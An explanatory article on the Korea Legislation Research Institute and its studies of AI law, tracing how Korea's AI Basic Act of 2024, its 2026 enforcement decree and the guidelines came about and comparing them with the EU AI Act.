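# The Korea Legislation Research Institute and the Legal Design of Korean AI Law

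## The institute, its place in Korean lawmaking and its AI studies up to 2023

The Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI, 한국법제연구원) is a state-funded research institute in Sejong, South Korea, that studies legislation. Its researchers have written about artificial intelligence since at least 2016, when South Korea had no general law on AI. The National Assembly, South Korea's parliament, passed such a law, the AI Basic Act, in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. KLRI does not make law, and many other people were studying the same subject, so it is unclear how much of the institute's work ended up in law.

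The National Assembly founded the institute through Act No. 4141 of 21 December 1989, and the institute opened in July 1990. Since January 1999 it has operated under a general act on state-funded research institutes. KLRI's *Introduction* translates the act's title as referring to "Local Government-Invested" institutes, which looks like a mistranslation because the money comes from the national government. The National Research Council, a public body that supervises such institutes in economics, the humanities and the social sciences, lists KLRI among its affiliates, along with better-known institutes such as the Korea Development Institute.

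In the *President's Message*, KLRI's president writes that the institute is the only government-funded one specializing in legislation and that it publishes about 300 research reports a year. In March 2025, KLRI (2025) put the number at more than 400, but that figure combines reports and publications, so the difference does not show growth. KLRI also translates Korean statutes into English, and the organization chart in its *Organization* includes an AI Legislation Team.

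KLRI mostly advises the government, and no bill has to go through it. It is easily confused with two other bodies. The Ministry of Government Legislation (the Legislation Ministry from here on) is part of the executive and reviews the government's draft bills and decrees. The National Assembly Research Service works for parliament.

### Statute, decree, notice, guideline

Korean rules on a subject like AI have several levels. Statutes, which only the National Assembly can pass, rank directly below the constitution. Legislators usually leave the details to an enforcement decree, which the president issues after the State Council (the cabinet) has deliberated on it. Ministers can also publish notices, which rank below decrees. Businesses must follow a notice where a statute or decree requires the minister to write it, but guidelines are not binding on anyone.

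An older statute, the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, shows how the layers depend on each other. Under its Article 21, businesses whose technology closely concerns people's lives or physical safety must meet certain technical standards. The decree settles which technologies count, and the minister of science publishes the standards in a notice. In December 2020, the month the act took effect, the government was holding the notice back because it thought the technology and the market were too immature. Businesses had a statutory duty to meet standards that did not exist. The ministries explained this in a joint plan for AI law, 관계부처 합동's *인공지능 법·제도·규제 정비 로드맵* (2020), a "roadmap" of legal reforms. (관계부처 합동, roughly "relevant ministries jointly", is the byline that Korean ministries use for shared papers.)

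### How a bill or a decree comes about

The government starts work on its own bills in the autumn of the previous year. The Legislation Ministry (법제처) describes the process in its handbook for officials, *2026년도 법제업무편람* (2026). The ministry sends out instructions by 31 October. By 30 November, each ministry replies with the bills it wants to pursue in the coming year, why it needs them, what interested groups think and when each step should happen. The Legislation Ministry then resolves overlaps and conflicts, reports the combined plan to the State Council and notifies the Assembly by 31 January.

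The ministry in charge drafts the bill, consults other ministries and publishes the draft for public comment, normally for 40 days. Officials then review any new regulatory burden, and the Legislation Ministry checks the legal drafting. The bill then goes to a meeting of vice-ministers, to the State Council, to the president and finally to the Assembly, where committees examine it before the full house votes.

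An enforcement decree follows the same route but goes no further than the president. The Legislation Ministry (법제처) puts the minimum at about 90 days: 40 days for comment, a month for the two reviews, two weeks for the meetings, and a week for the president's approval and publication in the gazette. The responsible ministry should submit its draft at least 45 days before the parent statute takes effect. The Legislation Ministry tracks progress with a traffic-light display, where red means the date has passed without a decree.

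Assembly members can skip nearly all of this. Their bills need the signatures of at least ten members, but no ministry has to consult anyone or review anything first. Critics blame this shortcut for much hasty legislation. In 2023 The Asia Business Daily gave the example of the "Yoon Chang-ho Act", a set of tougher drunk-driving penalties that the Constitutional Court had struck down.

The government can comment on members' bills, but only late in the process and from outside the Assembly. The Legislation Ministry screens each bill for constitutional problems, new regulation, cost, demands on government staffing and disagreement between ministries. The lead ministry gives other ministries at least ten days to respond. If they cannot agree, the Legislation Ministry can convene a council to settle on a common position, and the lead ministry sends the result to the Assembly as an opinion, which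 members are free to ignore.

A research institute can contribute to this process at several points, most of them early. A ministry can commission a study before it files its yearly plan, and it can also ask the researchers to draft articles. In 2021 the Asia Business Daily described one such arrangement, in which the Legislation Ministry chooses existing laws to review for how well they work and KLRI does the research on commission. A committee and the ministries concerned then discuss any amendments before the government adds them to its plans.

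While a draft is in progress, officials can invite researchers to expert meetings and hearings. During the public notice period, KLRI can send comments like anyone else, and the Legislation Ministry grades other ministries on how promptly and fully they answer. After that, KLRI has little influence over the draft. It has no vote in the State Council or the National Assembly, and its contacts with the Assembly are looser. For example, the National Assembly Law Library's *History* lists a joint seminar with the institute in December 2016.

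### Jang's study of 2018

In 2016 KLRI published a study of the international debate on AI by Sohn Seung-woo and Kim Yun-myung. The following year it published one by Choi Ji-yeon on the neutrality of algorithms and another by Kim Hyeong-geon on who should count as the author of a work that an AI system produces. On 31 October 2018 it published a broader study by the research fellow Jang Min-sun. For the study, Jang held three workshops with other scholars, presented interim findings on foreign legislation at a joint seminar with the National Assembly Library and surveyed experts.

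Jang (2018) focused on whether an AI system can hold rights and duties, who pays when one causes harm, and how developers can get the data they need while people keep control of their personal information.

Korean civil law gives rights to persons and treats things as objects of those rights. Jang saw no need to change that for "weak" AI, meaning software with limited autonomy within the algorithm its designers gave it. The European Parliament had suggested "electronic person" status for robots in 2017, but Jang read this as a way to settle liability, not as a claim that robots deserve rights.

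Liability was a harder question, because fault-based liability assumes a human with free will and so, in Jang's view, does not fit a machine. Courts might in some cases apply to AI the stricter rules for owners of structures and operators of cars. Product liability law would need new wording, since an injured person could hardly prove that an AI system had a defect or that the defect caused the damage. Jang also discussed "benefit liability", under which whoever gains convenience or efficiency from an AI system is liable when it goes wrong.

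Jang wanted to exclude anonymous information from data protection law but keep pseudonymised information under it, because someone with additional data can link pseudonymised information back to a person. Jang also suggested stronger rights for individuals, such as a right to refuse automated decisions. In 2020 the Assembly made wider use of pseudonymised data possible. But the EU's data protection regulation already drew the same distinction, so the resemblance to Jang's study is weak evidence that the study influenced the change.

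The study ends with seven proposals. The most notable in hindsight is that Korea should not write a framework act for AI. Legislators had recently introduced two framework bills, one on the "intelligent information society" and one on robots, and the robot bill would have given robots a form of electronic personality. Jang worried about overlap with existing statutes and preferred to amend and widen them.

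The remaining proposals were more general. Lawmakers should promote the industry while keeping AI beneficial and under human control. They should legislate for weak AI, leave legal personality for later, and address developers' ethics, user protection and responsibility for accidents. Society needed to agree on a liability rule, and if self-driving cars could not wait for one, they should have a special act. Data protection law should balance protection with use. Because legislation is slow, ethical guidelines could partly substitute for it in the meantime. The state should also set up a permanent system for assessing the effects of AI technology and AI law.

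Six years later the Assembly did the opposite of what Jang had advised on the framework act. The permanent assessment Jang had in mind differs from the similarly named impact assessment in the AI Basic Act. Jang's was a continuing review of the technology and the legislation as a whole, while an impact assessment under the act concerns how a particular product or service may affect people's basic rights.

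Jang's caution was common at the time. The study covers the United States, the EU, Germany, the United Kingdom and Japan, where Jang found governments funding research and issuing ethical guidelines. Hardly any country was drafting a general AI law. The main exception was self-driving cars, for which Germany had already amended its road traffic act.

### What 53 experts thought

Jang invited about 150 people to take the survey, which ran online from 11 to 19 October 2018, and 53 replied. The Korean society for AI and law, founded that May, helped by encouraging its members to take part. Thirty of the respondents worked in universities or research institutes and ten in legal practice, including courts and prosecutors' offices. Only four came from industry and two from legislatures. Each person chose the three most important and the three most urgent issues from a list of 15. The seven that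 most people called important were these:

| Issue | Among the three most important | Among the three most urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Liability when an AI malfunction causes an accident | 28 (52.8%) | 29 (54.7%) |
| Legal personality and responsibility of AI | 22 (41.5%) | 17 (32.1%) |
| Protection of personal data | 21 (39.6%) | 22 (41.5%) |
| Transparency and accountability of AI decisions | 18 (34.0%) | 14 (26.4%) |
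| Clearer and looser rules on using data | 17 (32.1%) | 28 (52.8%) |
| Shock to the labour market | 13 (24.5%) | 8 (15.1%) |
| Discrimination by algorithms | 10 (18.9%) | 12 (22.6%) |

Counting only first choices changes the order. Legal personality then ranks first for importance, chosen by 17 people, and data rules rank first for urgency, chosen by 21.

Jang also asked how Korea should adapt its laws. Nineteen people wanted to amend individual statutes within the existing system, 13 preferred to wait and see how self-regulation developed, 12 wanted a framework act on AI, and seven wanted a more fundamental overhaul. In a 2019 article about the survey, *인공지능의 법적 쟁점에 관한 전문가 의견조사*, Jang combines the first two groups and reports that about 60% favoured keeping the existing system. That grouping is reasonable, but the supporters of a framework act or an overhaul also total 19, as many as the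 supporters of amending individual statutes.

The answers on electronic personality can also be read in two ways. Twelve people thought the law should create it, 30 thought it necessary but premature, and 11 were against it. Jang counts roughly 80% who accept the need, but 77% either opposed it or thought it premature.

The survey had 53 respondents, so each accounts for almost two percentage points, and only six people separate first and second place on importance. The respondents were volunteers, many of them probably from one young scholarly society, so a margin of error would mean little. The difference between importance and urgency within the group is more reliable, with 17 people putting data rules among the most important issues and 28 putting them among the most urgent. The survey is decent evidence of what people already working on AI and law, most of them academics, were thinking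 about in October 2018, but it is poor evidence about industry or legislators and no evidence about the public.

The full study also has a smaller problem. In the table that breaks down urgency by occupation, the percentages are misaligned with their rows, so 43.3% of an industry group of four people appear to choose data rules. The overall totals still add up. The survey closed only 12 days before the date on the study, so Jang probably used it more to support conclusions than to reach them.

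### The roadmap of 2020 and the forum of 2023

The survey reappeared two years later in the ministries' roadmap of 24 December 2020. A task force of 40 academics and lawyers had done the preparatory work in 29 meetings between March and September, and the ministries settled on 30 legal reform tasks. Of these, 17 concerned AI in general (data, algorithms, legal personality, liability, ethics) and 13 particular fields such as medicine, finance and public administration.

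For the first half of 2021, the ministries planned a framework act on data and a right to demand an explanation of automated decisions and object to them. They scheduled the missing technical standards for high-risk AI for late 2022 and left legal personality and compensation for damage until 2023 or later. The 30 tasks did not include a general AI act. The ministries wanted to start with self-regulation and guidelines and change individual statutes where necessary, which is close to what Jang had recommended.

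In the version of their document that went to the approving meeting, marked as subject to change, the relevant ministries (관계부처 합동) cite KLRI's 2018 survey as their source for ranking legal personality and responsibility first among the important legal issues of the AI era. That ranking is correct only for respondents' first choices. Over all three choices, liability for accidents came first. The ministries then put off the question of legal personality until much stronger AI was in sight.

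So somebody in government had read KLRI's survey, but no source documents a larger role for the institute. The ministries do not name the 40 members of the task force, and they assign KLRI none of the 30 tasks. Its researchers may still have sat on the task force. The similarity between the roadmap and Jang's proposals does not show whether they did, because amending existing laws and starting with ethics was a common position at the time.

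By 2023 a framework act on AI was back under discussion. On 18 September, Hwang Jong-sung, head of the National Information Society Agency, a state agency for digital policy, was the invited speaker at KLRI's 57th Legislative Policy Forum in Seoul. Hwang called for the early enactment of a framework act, efforts to win public support, and better conditions for regulatory sandboxes, in which firms can test products under relaxed rules.

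KLRI (2023) presents all of this as Hwang's opinion. The institute hosted a guest who held the opposite position to Jang's, but the event does not show that it had abandoned Jang's position. Earlier guests in the series included Lee Wan-kyu, then minister of government legislation, whose ministry reviews every bill the government drafts.

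## 2024: comparison with the EU and the passing of the AI Basic Act

KLRI set up an AI Legislation Team in 2024, just as parliament was starting again on a general AI law. The previous National Assembly's bills had lapsed in May. The EU AI Act came into force on 1 August, which gave Korean researchers a finished law to study. According to KLRI (2024), the team aims to create and improve legislation that promotes AI while minimizing its risks and side effects. Its first head was the research fellow Lee Yoo-bong.

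### The forums of 2024

The team's third research forum, on 19 August, dealt with who should oversee AI. Lee Jae-hoon, a law professor at Hankuk University of Foreign Studies, explained how the EU act is enforced and what the European Commission and its AI Office do. Ra Ki-won, an associate research fellow at KLRI, covered the United States and the United Kingdom, and argued that South Korea needed a central organization responsible for AI safety, as well as research institutions to study it. A third speaker, from the Korea Institute of Public Administration, described Korea's own policy and its new National AI Committee. According to KLRI (2024), officials who worked on AI services and legislation joined the discussion afterwards. In October, Ra, Lee Yoo-bong and Yoon Gil-jun published a 227-page study of AI use and regulation, *AI 활용과 대응을 위한 입법분야 조사 연구* (2024).

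The November forum was a bigger event, which KLRI held with the Legislation Ministry on the 12th for about 150 people. Juha Heikkilä, the European Commission's adviser on AI, gave the keynote on the structure of the EU act, and Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser at the European Parliament, spoke in the first session. Other speakers came from Stanford University and the Alan Turing Institute in Britain. Lee Yoo-bong spoke about legislating for workplaces that people share with AI. Yeom Jae-ho, the vice chair of the National AI Committee, also took part. Two weeks later an Assembly committee settled the text of the AI Basic Act, so the forum came late for anyone hoping to change it.

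KLRI's other foreign partnerships are mostly Asian and only partly about AI. KLRI and the Legislation Ministry have held the Asian Legislative Experts Symposium since 2013, and its 2024 theme was legal technology, with speakers from Singapore and China (KLRI, 2024). The institute also runs a network for exchanging legislative information in Asia and trains foreign officials in Korean law. In March 2025, KLRI and the Korea Development Institute held a symposium on law and economics with speakers from five Asian jurisdictions (KLRI, 2025).

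### The public law report and the impact assessment study

On 31 December 2024 the institute published *Tasks of Public Law in Responding to Social Changes in the AI Era*, a 295-page report. The institute had discussed the same theme that August at a conference with the Korean Public Law Association. One part of the report describes the EU AI Act's definition of AI, its risk classes, its scope and the powers it delegates to the European Commission.

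The EU act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk (unacceptable, high, limited and minimal) and adds a separate category for general-purpose models. The Korean journal article *유럽연합 인공지능법(AI Act) 최종안의 주요 내용과 입법적 시사점* (2024) explains that the act also covers providers outside the EU whose systems have users inside it.

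The delegated powers rest on Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows legislators to let the Commission supplement or amend the non-essential parts of a law. For example, the Commission can change the list of high-risk uses, but the European Parliament or the Council can block the change. A Korean enforcement decree serves a similar purpose but is not subject to such a veto.

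KLRI's own recommendations in the report are less definite. The report distinguishes between regulating AI as a tool, regulating the tool together with its infrastructure, and treating AI as infrastructure for society as a whole. It then proposes a framework that supports growth while guarding against uses of AI that violate constitutional values, a description that would fit almost any AI law. The report is more direct about cybersecurity. It finds that Korean cybersecurity law is split between the public sector, the private sector and critical infrastructure, and it criticizes the AI bills for neglecting the subject.

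Lee Yoo-bong's "Legislative Studies for AI Impact Assessments" (KLRI's English title) belongs to the same year's research. Lee presented it in March 2025, when the AI Basic Act already had an article on impact assessments. KLRI's notice of the event lists no proposals from the study, and the title doesn't show whether Lee wanted assessments to be mandatory, voluntary or something else.

### How 19 bills became one act

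Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, gives a detailed account of the legislation in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026). Park is not a neutral source, since he advised the Science Ministry in 2021 not to copy the EU and later worked on proposals to amend the act. Still, his account names the drafters, and KLRI is not among them.

The government put an AI law on its agenda in December 2019. The Science Ministry gave the drafting to the National Information Society Agency and convened four successive task forces, mainly of practising lawyers, scholars and other experts, to support it. At KLRI's forum in September 2023, the agency's head, Hwang Jong-sung, recommended a law that the agency itself had been drafting.

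Members of the 2020–2024 Assembly introduced nine AI bills according to Lee & Ko's *Latest Legislative Trends in Korea Regarding AI*, or eleven according to Park. A subcommittee approved a merged version in February 2023, but citizens' groups objected to its principle that the state should allow new AI first and regulate it later. In August 2023 the National Human Rights Commission, a state body, asked the Assembly to delete the principle and introduce human rights impact assessments. The bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended.

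In the new Assembly, members started over with 19 bills. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a note by a Korean law firm, lists five from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two introduced jointly. The committee for science and broadcasting merged them on 26 November 2024. The bills could skip the reviews that government bills face because members had introduced them.

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law a week later, and the Assembly impeached Yoon, but the AI bill kept moving. On 17 December the chair of the judiciary committee conceded that it might be incomplete and said the Assembly should pass it anyway and fix it later, a law "taken forward with the passenger doors open". The full house passed it on 26 December. Choi, in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, describes the support as overwhelming and bipartisan. (Choi Kyung-jin,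 a law professor at Gachon University, had spoken at KLRI's November forum.)

### Promotion and regulation in one law

Most of the act is about promoting AI. The science minister must write a national plan every three years, and the state can support training data, data centres, standards, start-ups and the hiring of specialists. The act also gives a legal basis to the National AI Committee, which the president chairs, and to an AI Safety Institute. Park describes the combination of promotion and regulation as logrolling, because industry wanted the promotion, while activists and progressive members would not have accepted it without regulation. Yang Seung-yeop of the Korea Labor Institute, in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (2025), likewise finds that the act mixes European and American approaches and leans towards industry.

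The regulatory half binds "AI business operators", which are businesses that either develop and provide AI or use somebody else's AI to provide products and services. A "user" is whoever receives such a product or service. An "affected person" is anyone whose life, safety or rights the product or service significantly affects, even if they do not use it.

The strictest general duties apply to high-impact AI, meaning systems that may significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in one of the areas the act lists. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists ten areas, including energy, drinking water, medical devices, transport, the use of biometric data in criminal investigations, school assessment, and judgments such as hiring and loan decisions. The government can add more areas by decree.

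Earlier drafts had called this category "high-risk AI", as the EU does. Lee Hae-min, an opposition member who had worked at Google, proposed "high-impact AI" instead. In The Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Lee Haemin, who proposed 'High-Impact AI', says "Regulation must be practical"*, Lee said that the two terms cover much the same industries. Lee considered the difference philosophical, because a law about impact should also protect people who never use the product, such as a celebrity whose voice a company used to train a model. Park traces the wording to Canada, whose AI bill would also have regulated "high-impact" systems but expired in January 2025.

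The duties are in Articles 31 to 35:

- **Article 31, transparency.** Operators must tell users in advance that a product runs on high-impact or generative AI. They must also label what generative AI produces, and make the label clear where sound, images or video could pass for real.
- **Article 32, safety.** For systems trained with more computation than a threshold set by decree, operators must find and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor accidents and report to the minister.
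- **Article 33, classification.** Operators must check for themselves whether their AI is high-impact. If unsure, they can ask the minister.
- **Article 34, high-impact AI.** Operators need plans for managing risk, protecting users and explaining results as far as is technically feasible. People must oversee the system, and the operator must keep records of its safety measures.
- **Article 35, impact assessment.** Operators "must endeavor" to assess in advance how a high-impact product may affect people's basic rights. Public bodies must give priority to products that have gone through an assessment.

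Lee Hae-min's reason for the term "high-impact" fits these duties poorly. Article 31 requires operators to notify users, and Article 34 requires a plan to protect users. Park finds that only the impact assessment protects affected persons, and it is the only duty that operators just have to try to fulfill.

Businesses have different complaints. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that training computation is a poor guide to risk and that Articles 33 to 35 require too much paperwork. ITIF wants the AI Safety Institute to test systems already in use instead. Such tests would at least produce evidence about real failures, though some of it would come only after harm had occurred.

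### How far the act follows the EU

The Korean definition of an AI system is close to the EU's, with the same elements of autonomy, inference and influence on real or virtual environments. Both resemble the OECD's definition, so the similarity does not show that the Korean drafters copied the EU's.

The largest difference is that the EU prohibits practices such as social scoring and certain kinds of manipulation, while the Korean act bans no AI practices. Citizens' groups wanted similar bans in Korea, but Lee Hae-min replied that one "cannot regulate imagination" and that later laws could deal with particular fields. The EU act uses four risk levels, whereas the Korean act attaches duties to three overlapping categories: high-impact AI, generative AI and systems above the computation threshold.

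The EU's rule on impact assessments is stricter than Korea's but narrower. Article 27 of the EU act requires certain deployers (organizations that use a high-risk system in their work) to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private organizations that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Korea's article covers every kind of high-impact product, but an operator who skips the assessment faces no fine or corrective order.

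The EU act has much larger penalties than the Korean act. It allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, and up to €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. The Korean maximum is 30 million won, about $20,000. According to Shin & Kim, a company can be fined only for failing to give advance notice that a service uses AI, failing to appoint a local representative where a foreign business needs one, or disobeying an order from the minister. A company with no risk management plan would therefore not be fined unless it ignored an order to make one. For a large developer, the order is probably a greater threat than the fine, since the minister can suspend a service.

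### A hiring tool under both laws

Park works through the case of a tool that screens job applicants. One company develops it and a start-up resells it unchanged. An employer then uses it on an applicant. The two laws treat the four parties like this, if one follows the Science Ministry's later guidelines on the Korean act:

| Party | EU AI Act | AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provider, with the main duties for high-risk AI | Operator, with duties for high-impact AI |
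| Reseller | Distributor, with lighter duties such as checking the safety marking | Operator, with many of the same duties as the developer |
| Employer | Deployer, who must supervise the tool and inform applicants | User, whom the operators must inform and protect |
| Applicant | Affected person, whom the duties protect | Affected person, whom only the impact assessment covers |

Under the EU act, the developer must manage the tool's risks and design it so that people can oversee it. The employer must assign someone to oversee it and tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them. If the tool were also used to infer candidates' emotions from their faces, the EU's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace would probably rule it out.

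In South Korea, the developer and the reseller must tell the employer that the product uses AI, which the employer presumably already knows. Article 31 doesn't require anyone to tell the job applicant. Jang Yeo-kyung, a director of the Institute for Digital Rights, considers this the act's biggest fault, and said in a January 2026 interview that the law lets off the hospitals and companies that use AI on patients and job applicants.

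The statute can also be read another way. Park thinks that a business which works "by use of" another company's AI is more naturally a deployer, and that the act was meant to bind employers like this one. However, the same definition refers to providing AI products or services, and an employer provides neither to the applicant. The National Assembly Research Service pointed out this problem in March 2025, when it reported that the act distinguishes developers from service providers without clearly dividing their responsibilities, according to MLex's *South Korea AI law may need revisions before implementation, research says* (2025).

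Under Article 27 of the EU AI Act, a private employer would usually not have to do an impact assessment for a hiring tool, because hiring is not one of the private uses the article covers, but a city government hiring clerks would. In Korea, the tool's supplier must try to do an assessment, and the city government only has to give priority to tools whose suppliers have done one. APC (2025), an international network of digital rights groups, records complaints that Korean public institutions adopted AI recruitment systems without properly assessing their risks or performance.

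### KLRI's proposals and the text of the act

Ra's call for safety research is the proposal that most closely matches the act. Article 12 of the act, which passed four months after Ra asked for research institutions, provides for an AI Safety Institute. But Britain and the United States, the two countries Ra was describing, already had such institutes, and South Korea had hosted an international AI safety summit in May. The central organization Ra proposed is harder to find in the act, which leaves policy to the National AI Committee and enforcement to the science minister.

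Article 35 of the act covers impact assessments, but without Lee Yoo-bong's recommendations there is little to compare it with. The Human Rights Commission had asked for impact assessments in 2023. Another Korean study, *공공분야 인공지능서비스의 영향평가제도 도입에 관한 연구*, proposed a legal basis for them in the public sector, including a check on basic rights. The Science Ministry later gave the work on an impact assessment guideline to the Korea Information Society Development Institute. A researcher from that institute had taken part in KLRI's August forum, but this doesn't show what anyone learned there.

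The public law report's framework of growth plus safeguards also resembles the act. But a members' bill of July 2021 already had both promotion and trust in its title, and KLRI published the report five days after the final vote. The report's complaint about cybersecurity apparently had no effect on the text, since none of the article headings in KLRI's English version (2025) mentions cybersecurity.

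Many others besides KLRI also looked to the EU for comparison. In October 2024 the Software Policy & Research Institute published a report by 안, 박 and 장 on the EU act's risk classes and duties. American software companies had been commenting on Korean plans since 2021, and citizens' groups were asking for an EU-style law independently of KLRI. According to Park, the ministry chose a general law because it wanted speed and wider authority and needed to win over the citizens' groups.

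Park credits KLRI only as the source of an English translation of the act. Some KLRI researchers may have advised the drafters without appearing in Park's account, which concentrates on the ministry and its critics. But in its notices about the 2024 forums and research results, KLRI does not claim any part in the act.

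## 2025 and 2026: the enforcement decree, the English text and the first amendments

The AI Basic Act left many details to a presidential decree, which the Science Ministry had about 13 months to write. In January 2025 the ministry set up a task force of some 80 experts. According to Park, it also divided five guidelines among four organizations. The National Information Society Agency took the guideline for deciding which AI counts as high-impact, and the Telecommunications Technology Association, a standards body, took the two on operators' duties and transparency. The AI Safety Institute took the one on safety, and the Korea Information Society Development Institute took the one on impact assessment.

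In April 2025 Hwang Jeong-a, one of the few former scientists on the Assembly's science committee, proposed a bill to postpone enforcement by three years. The committee did not support the bill, and the Human Rights Commission objected to a delay.

On 8 September the ministry showed a first draft of the decree to the National AI Strategy Committee, the new government's successor to the National AI Committee. Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* reported that the draft followed a principle of "minimum necessary regulation". Drafts of two notices and the five guidelines came on 17 September. The formal comment period opened on 12 November and ran for 40 days, according to Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*.

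The president signed Presidential Decree No. 36053 on 21 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026). The act and the decree took effect the next day, as the government had confirmed in MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026).

The schedule was tight. The Legislation Ministry's handbook allows about 90 days from the start of the comment period, but the Science Ministry had 71 days. Businesses got the signed decree one day before they had to comply with it, and the final guidelines on the day itself.

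### What the decree and guidelines settle

The safety duties apply to AI systems trained with at least 10^26 floating-point operations. This is the total number of operations, although the English version of the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mistakenly adds "per second". California uses the same threshold, and the EU's is a tenth of that. According to Park, the duties apply only if the system also uses state-of-the-art technology and poses a risk of broad and significant effects on life, physical safety or basic rights.

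No Korean model had reached the threshold when Park wrote in early 2026. The research group Epoch AI estimated that two American models, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, had passed it, at 5 × 10^26 and 3.8 × 10^26 floating-point operations. Park wants the ministry to reconsider the figure because models increasingly gain ability from computation they do while answering, which a threshold based on training doesn't count.

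The November draft requires a business checking whether its AI is high-impact to consider the area of use, how severe and frequent the risks are, and how they affect basic rights. A business that is still unsure can ask the ministry, which should answer within 30 days. The ministry can extend this deadline once by another 30 days if it gives its reasons in writing.

The guideline on high-impact AI defines the category much more narrowly than the statute suggests. Hiring counts only where the process is fully automated, and health care only where medical staff cannot actively intervene. The guideline limits electricity and water supply and some public services in the same way. Loan decisions, school tests and certain police uses of biometric data remain on the list in some form. Officials said that few systems currently qualify apart from self-driving cars at Level 4 and above, which need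 no human driver in at least some conditions.

So a tool that ranks job applicants would probably not count as high-impact, as long as a recruiter makes the decision. Employers could easily use this to avoid the high-impact rules, since a recruiter who approves every ranking unread is still formally the decision-maker.

The rules on generated content depend on where people see it. Inside a service, a logo or a line of text on the screen is enough. Once a user can download or share the content, it needs a mark that either people or machines can read, and a machine-readable mark must come with at least one visible or audible notice. Realistic fake images, sound and video always need a mark that people can recognize. Park points out that anyone can crop a visible logo out of a picture, and that the act does not bind the private users who make most deepfakes.

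Operators can use a contract, a manual, the packaging or a shop sign to give the separate advance notice that a product runs on AI. The November draft waived notice and labelling where the use of AI is obvious or purely internal to a business.

The act does not cover AI used only for defence or national security. Makers of digital medical products, nuclear facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships are exempt from some or all of the high-impact duties if they comply with their own sector's laws. The draft also exempted resellers from duties the developer had already fulfilled.

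A foreign company needs a local representative if it meets any of four tests. The first three are annual revenue of 1 trillion won (about $670 million), AI revenue of 10 billion won, and an average of a million users a day in South Korea. The fourth test in the draft decree was a ministry request for data after an incident, but in Park's account of the final decree it is a previous fine under the act.

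The duties have applied since January 2026, but for at least the first year the ministry will not impose fines and will investigate only serious cases, such as deaths or human rights abuses.

### KLRI and the drafting

Neither Park nor the ministry's November announcement describes a formal role for KLRI in the decree or mentions a KLRI study or comment. The institute was not assigned any of the five guidelines. But Park does not name the 80 experts on the task force, so some may have come from KLRI.

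The institute's researchers discussed the act in public. By June 2025 Jeong Won-jun headed the AI Legislation Team, and Asia Business Daily's *Joint Academic Conference on "Legislative Policy Direction and Legal Affairs Tasks* announced a talk by Jeong on the act's contents and future. Two months later the team's head spoke to the technology news site DIGITIMES. This was presumably Jeong, but Chiang and Chan do not name the researcher in *Lessons from South Korea as Taiwan prepares AI basic law*.

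The team head told them that because AI develops so quickly, the act had to include many things that are hard to define precisely, which makes it look too broad. Legislators needed to work out what belongs in a basic law, what to leave to more specific laws, and how these fit together. The article adds, apparently still paraphrasing the team head, that the law should define clearly whom it regulates but can leave some flexibility in their obligations. Too much detail in decrees or guidelines could lead to overregulation.

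The ministry did nearly the reverse. It used a guideline, which does not bind the courts, to settle whom the act regulates. Another guideline splits the duties for high-impact AI into 23 items, of which 21 apply to developers and 19 to resellers.

### The dispute over whom the rules protect

Park argues that the ministry changed the purpose of the act without amending it. The ministry did this mostly through the guidelines and little through the decree. The statute had also made this easier, because most of its duties already protected users rather than affected persons.

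The guideline on high-impact AI does not cover businesses that use AI only in their own work, so the employer in the hiring example counts as a user. A hospital that diagnoses patients with a purchased system is also a user. The developer and the reseller must protect the hospital, but nobody has a clear legal duty to protect the patient.

Park compares the result to telecommunications law, which protects customers from powerful network companies, and notes that the ministry's AI division grew out of a telecoms regulator. An AI developer rarely has that kind of power over a hospital, which can protect itself by contract. The history may have played a part, but Park also mentions a simpler explanation, that the ministry didn't want to regulate every business in the country that uses AI.

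The ministry's reading causes practical problems too. The guidelines assign developers much of the work of monitoring a system in use, when they often no longer have access to it. They also call for developers to provide information and training to the businesses that pass their AI on, but a developer who has posted a model for public download can't know who those businesses are. Resellers, many of them start-ups, must try to assess how a product will affect people they never meet.

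The guidelines are inconsistent about this. They recommend that operators also consider affected persons and collect their opinions every three or six months, but Park finds no basis for this recommendation in the statute.

A court could reject the ministry's interpretation and, as Park does, read the act as binding the hospital. The law firm Cooley's overview, *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), likewise advises that an EU "deployer", which the hospital would be, could be either type of Korean operator. A hospital that relies on the guideline therefore takes some legal risk.

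Park makes a strong case on the text, though Park also belonged to a division of the National AI Strategy Committee and helped shape its call for amendments. Park proposes dropping many duties at the stage where AI is in use and limiting compulsory impact assessments to public bodies at first. Park is not seeking a stricter law overall, and would rely on sector-specific laws for the rest.

Sangeun Lee (2025) reported in *S. Korea* that citizens' groups called the regulation in the draft decree "virtually non-existent", while industry said it would "hinder AI competitiveness". In December 2025 the Human Rights Commission asked the ministry to strengthen the draft to protect human dignity and other rights.

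Companies complained that the rules were vague and burdensome. In October 2025, the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the ministry to divide responsibilities clearly between developers and the businesses that use their systems. It also asked the ministry not to require outside certification, and to apply high-impact duties to finished systems rather than the models inside them. In a second comment, on 22 December, it repeated its concerns and addressed duties the ministry had since added.

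Chiang and Chan report two further objections. A professor at Hanyang University said that the act's three triggers (area of use, computing power and generative AI) are mild on their own but add up when a product meets two or three. A lawyer expected contract disputes because it was unclear who had to give users advance notice.

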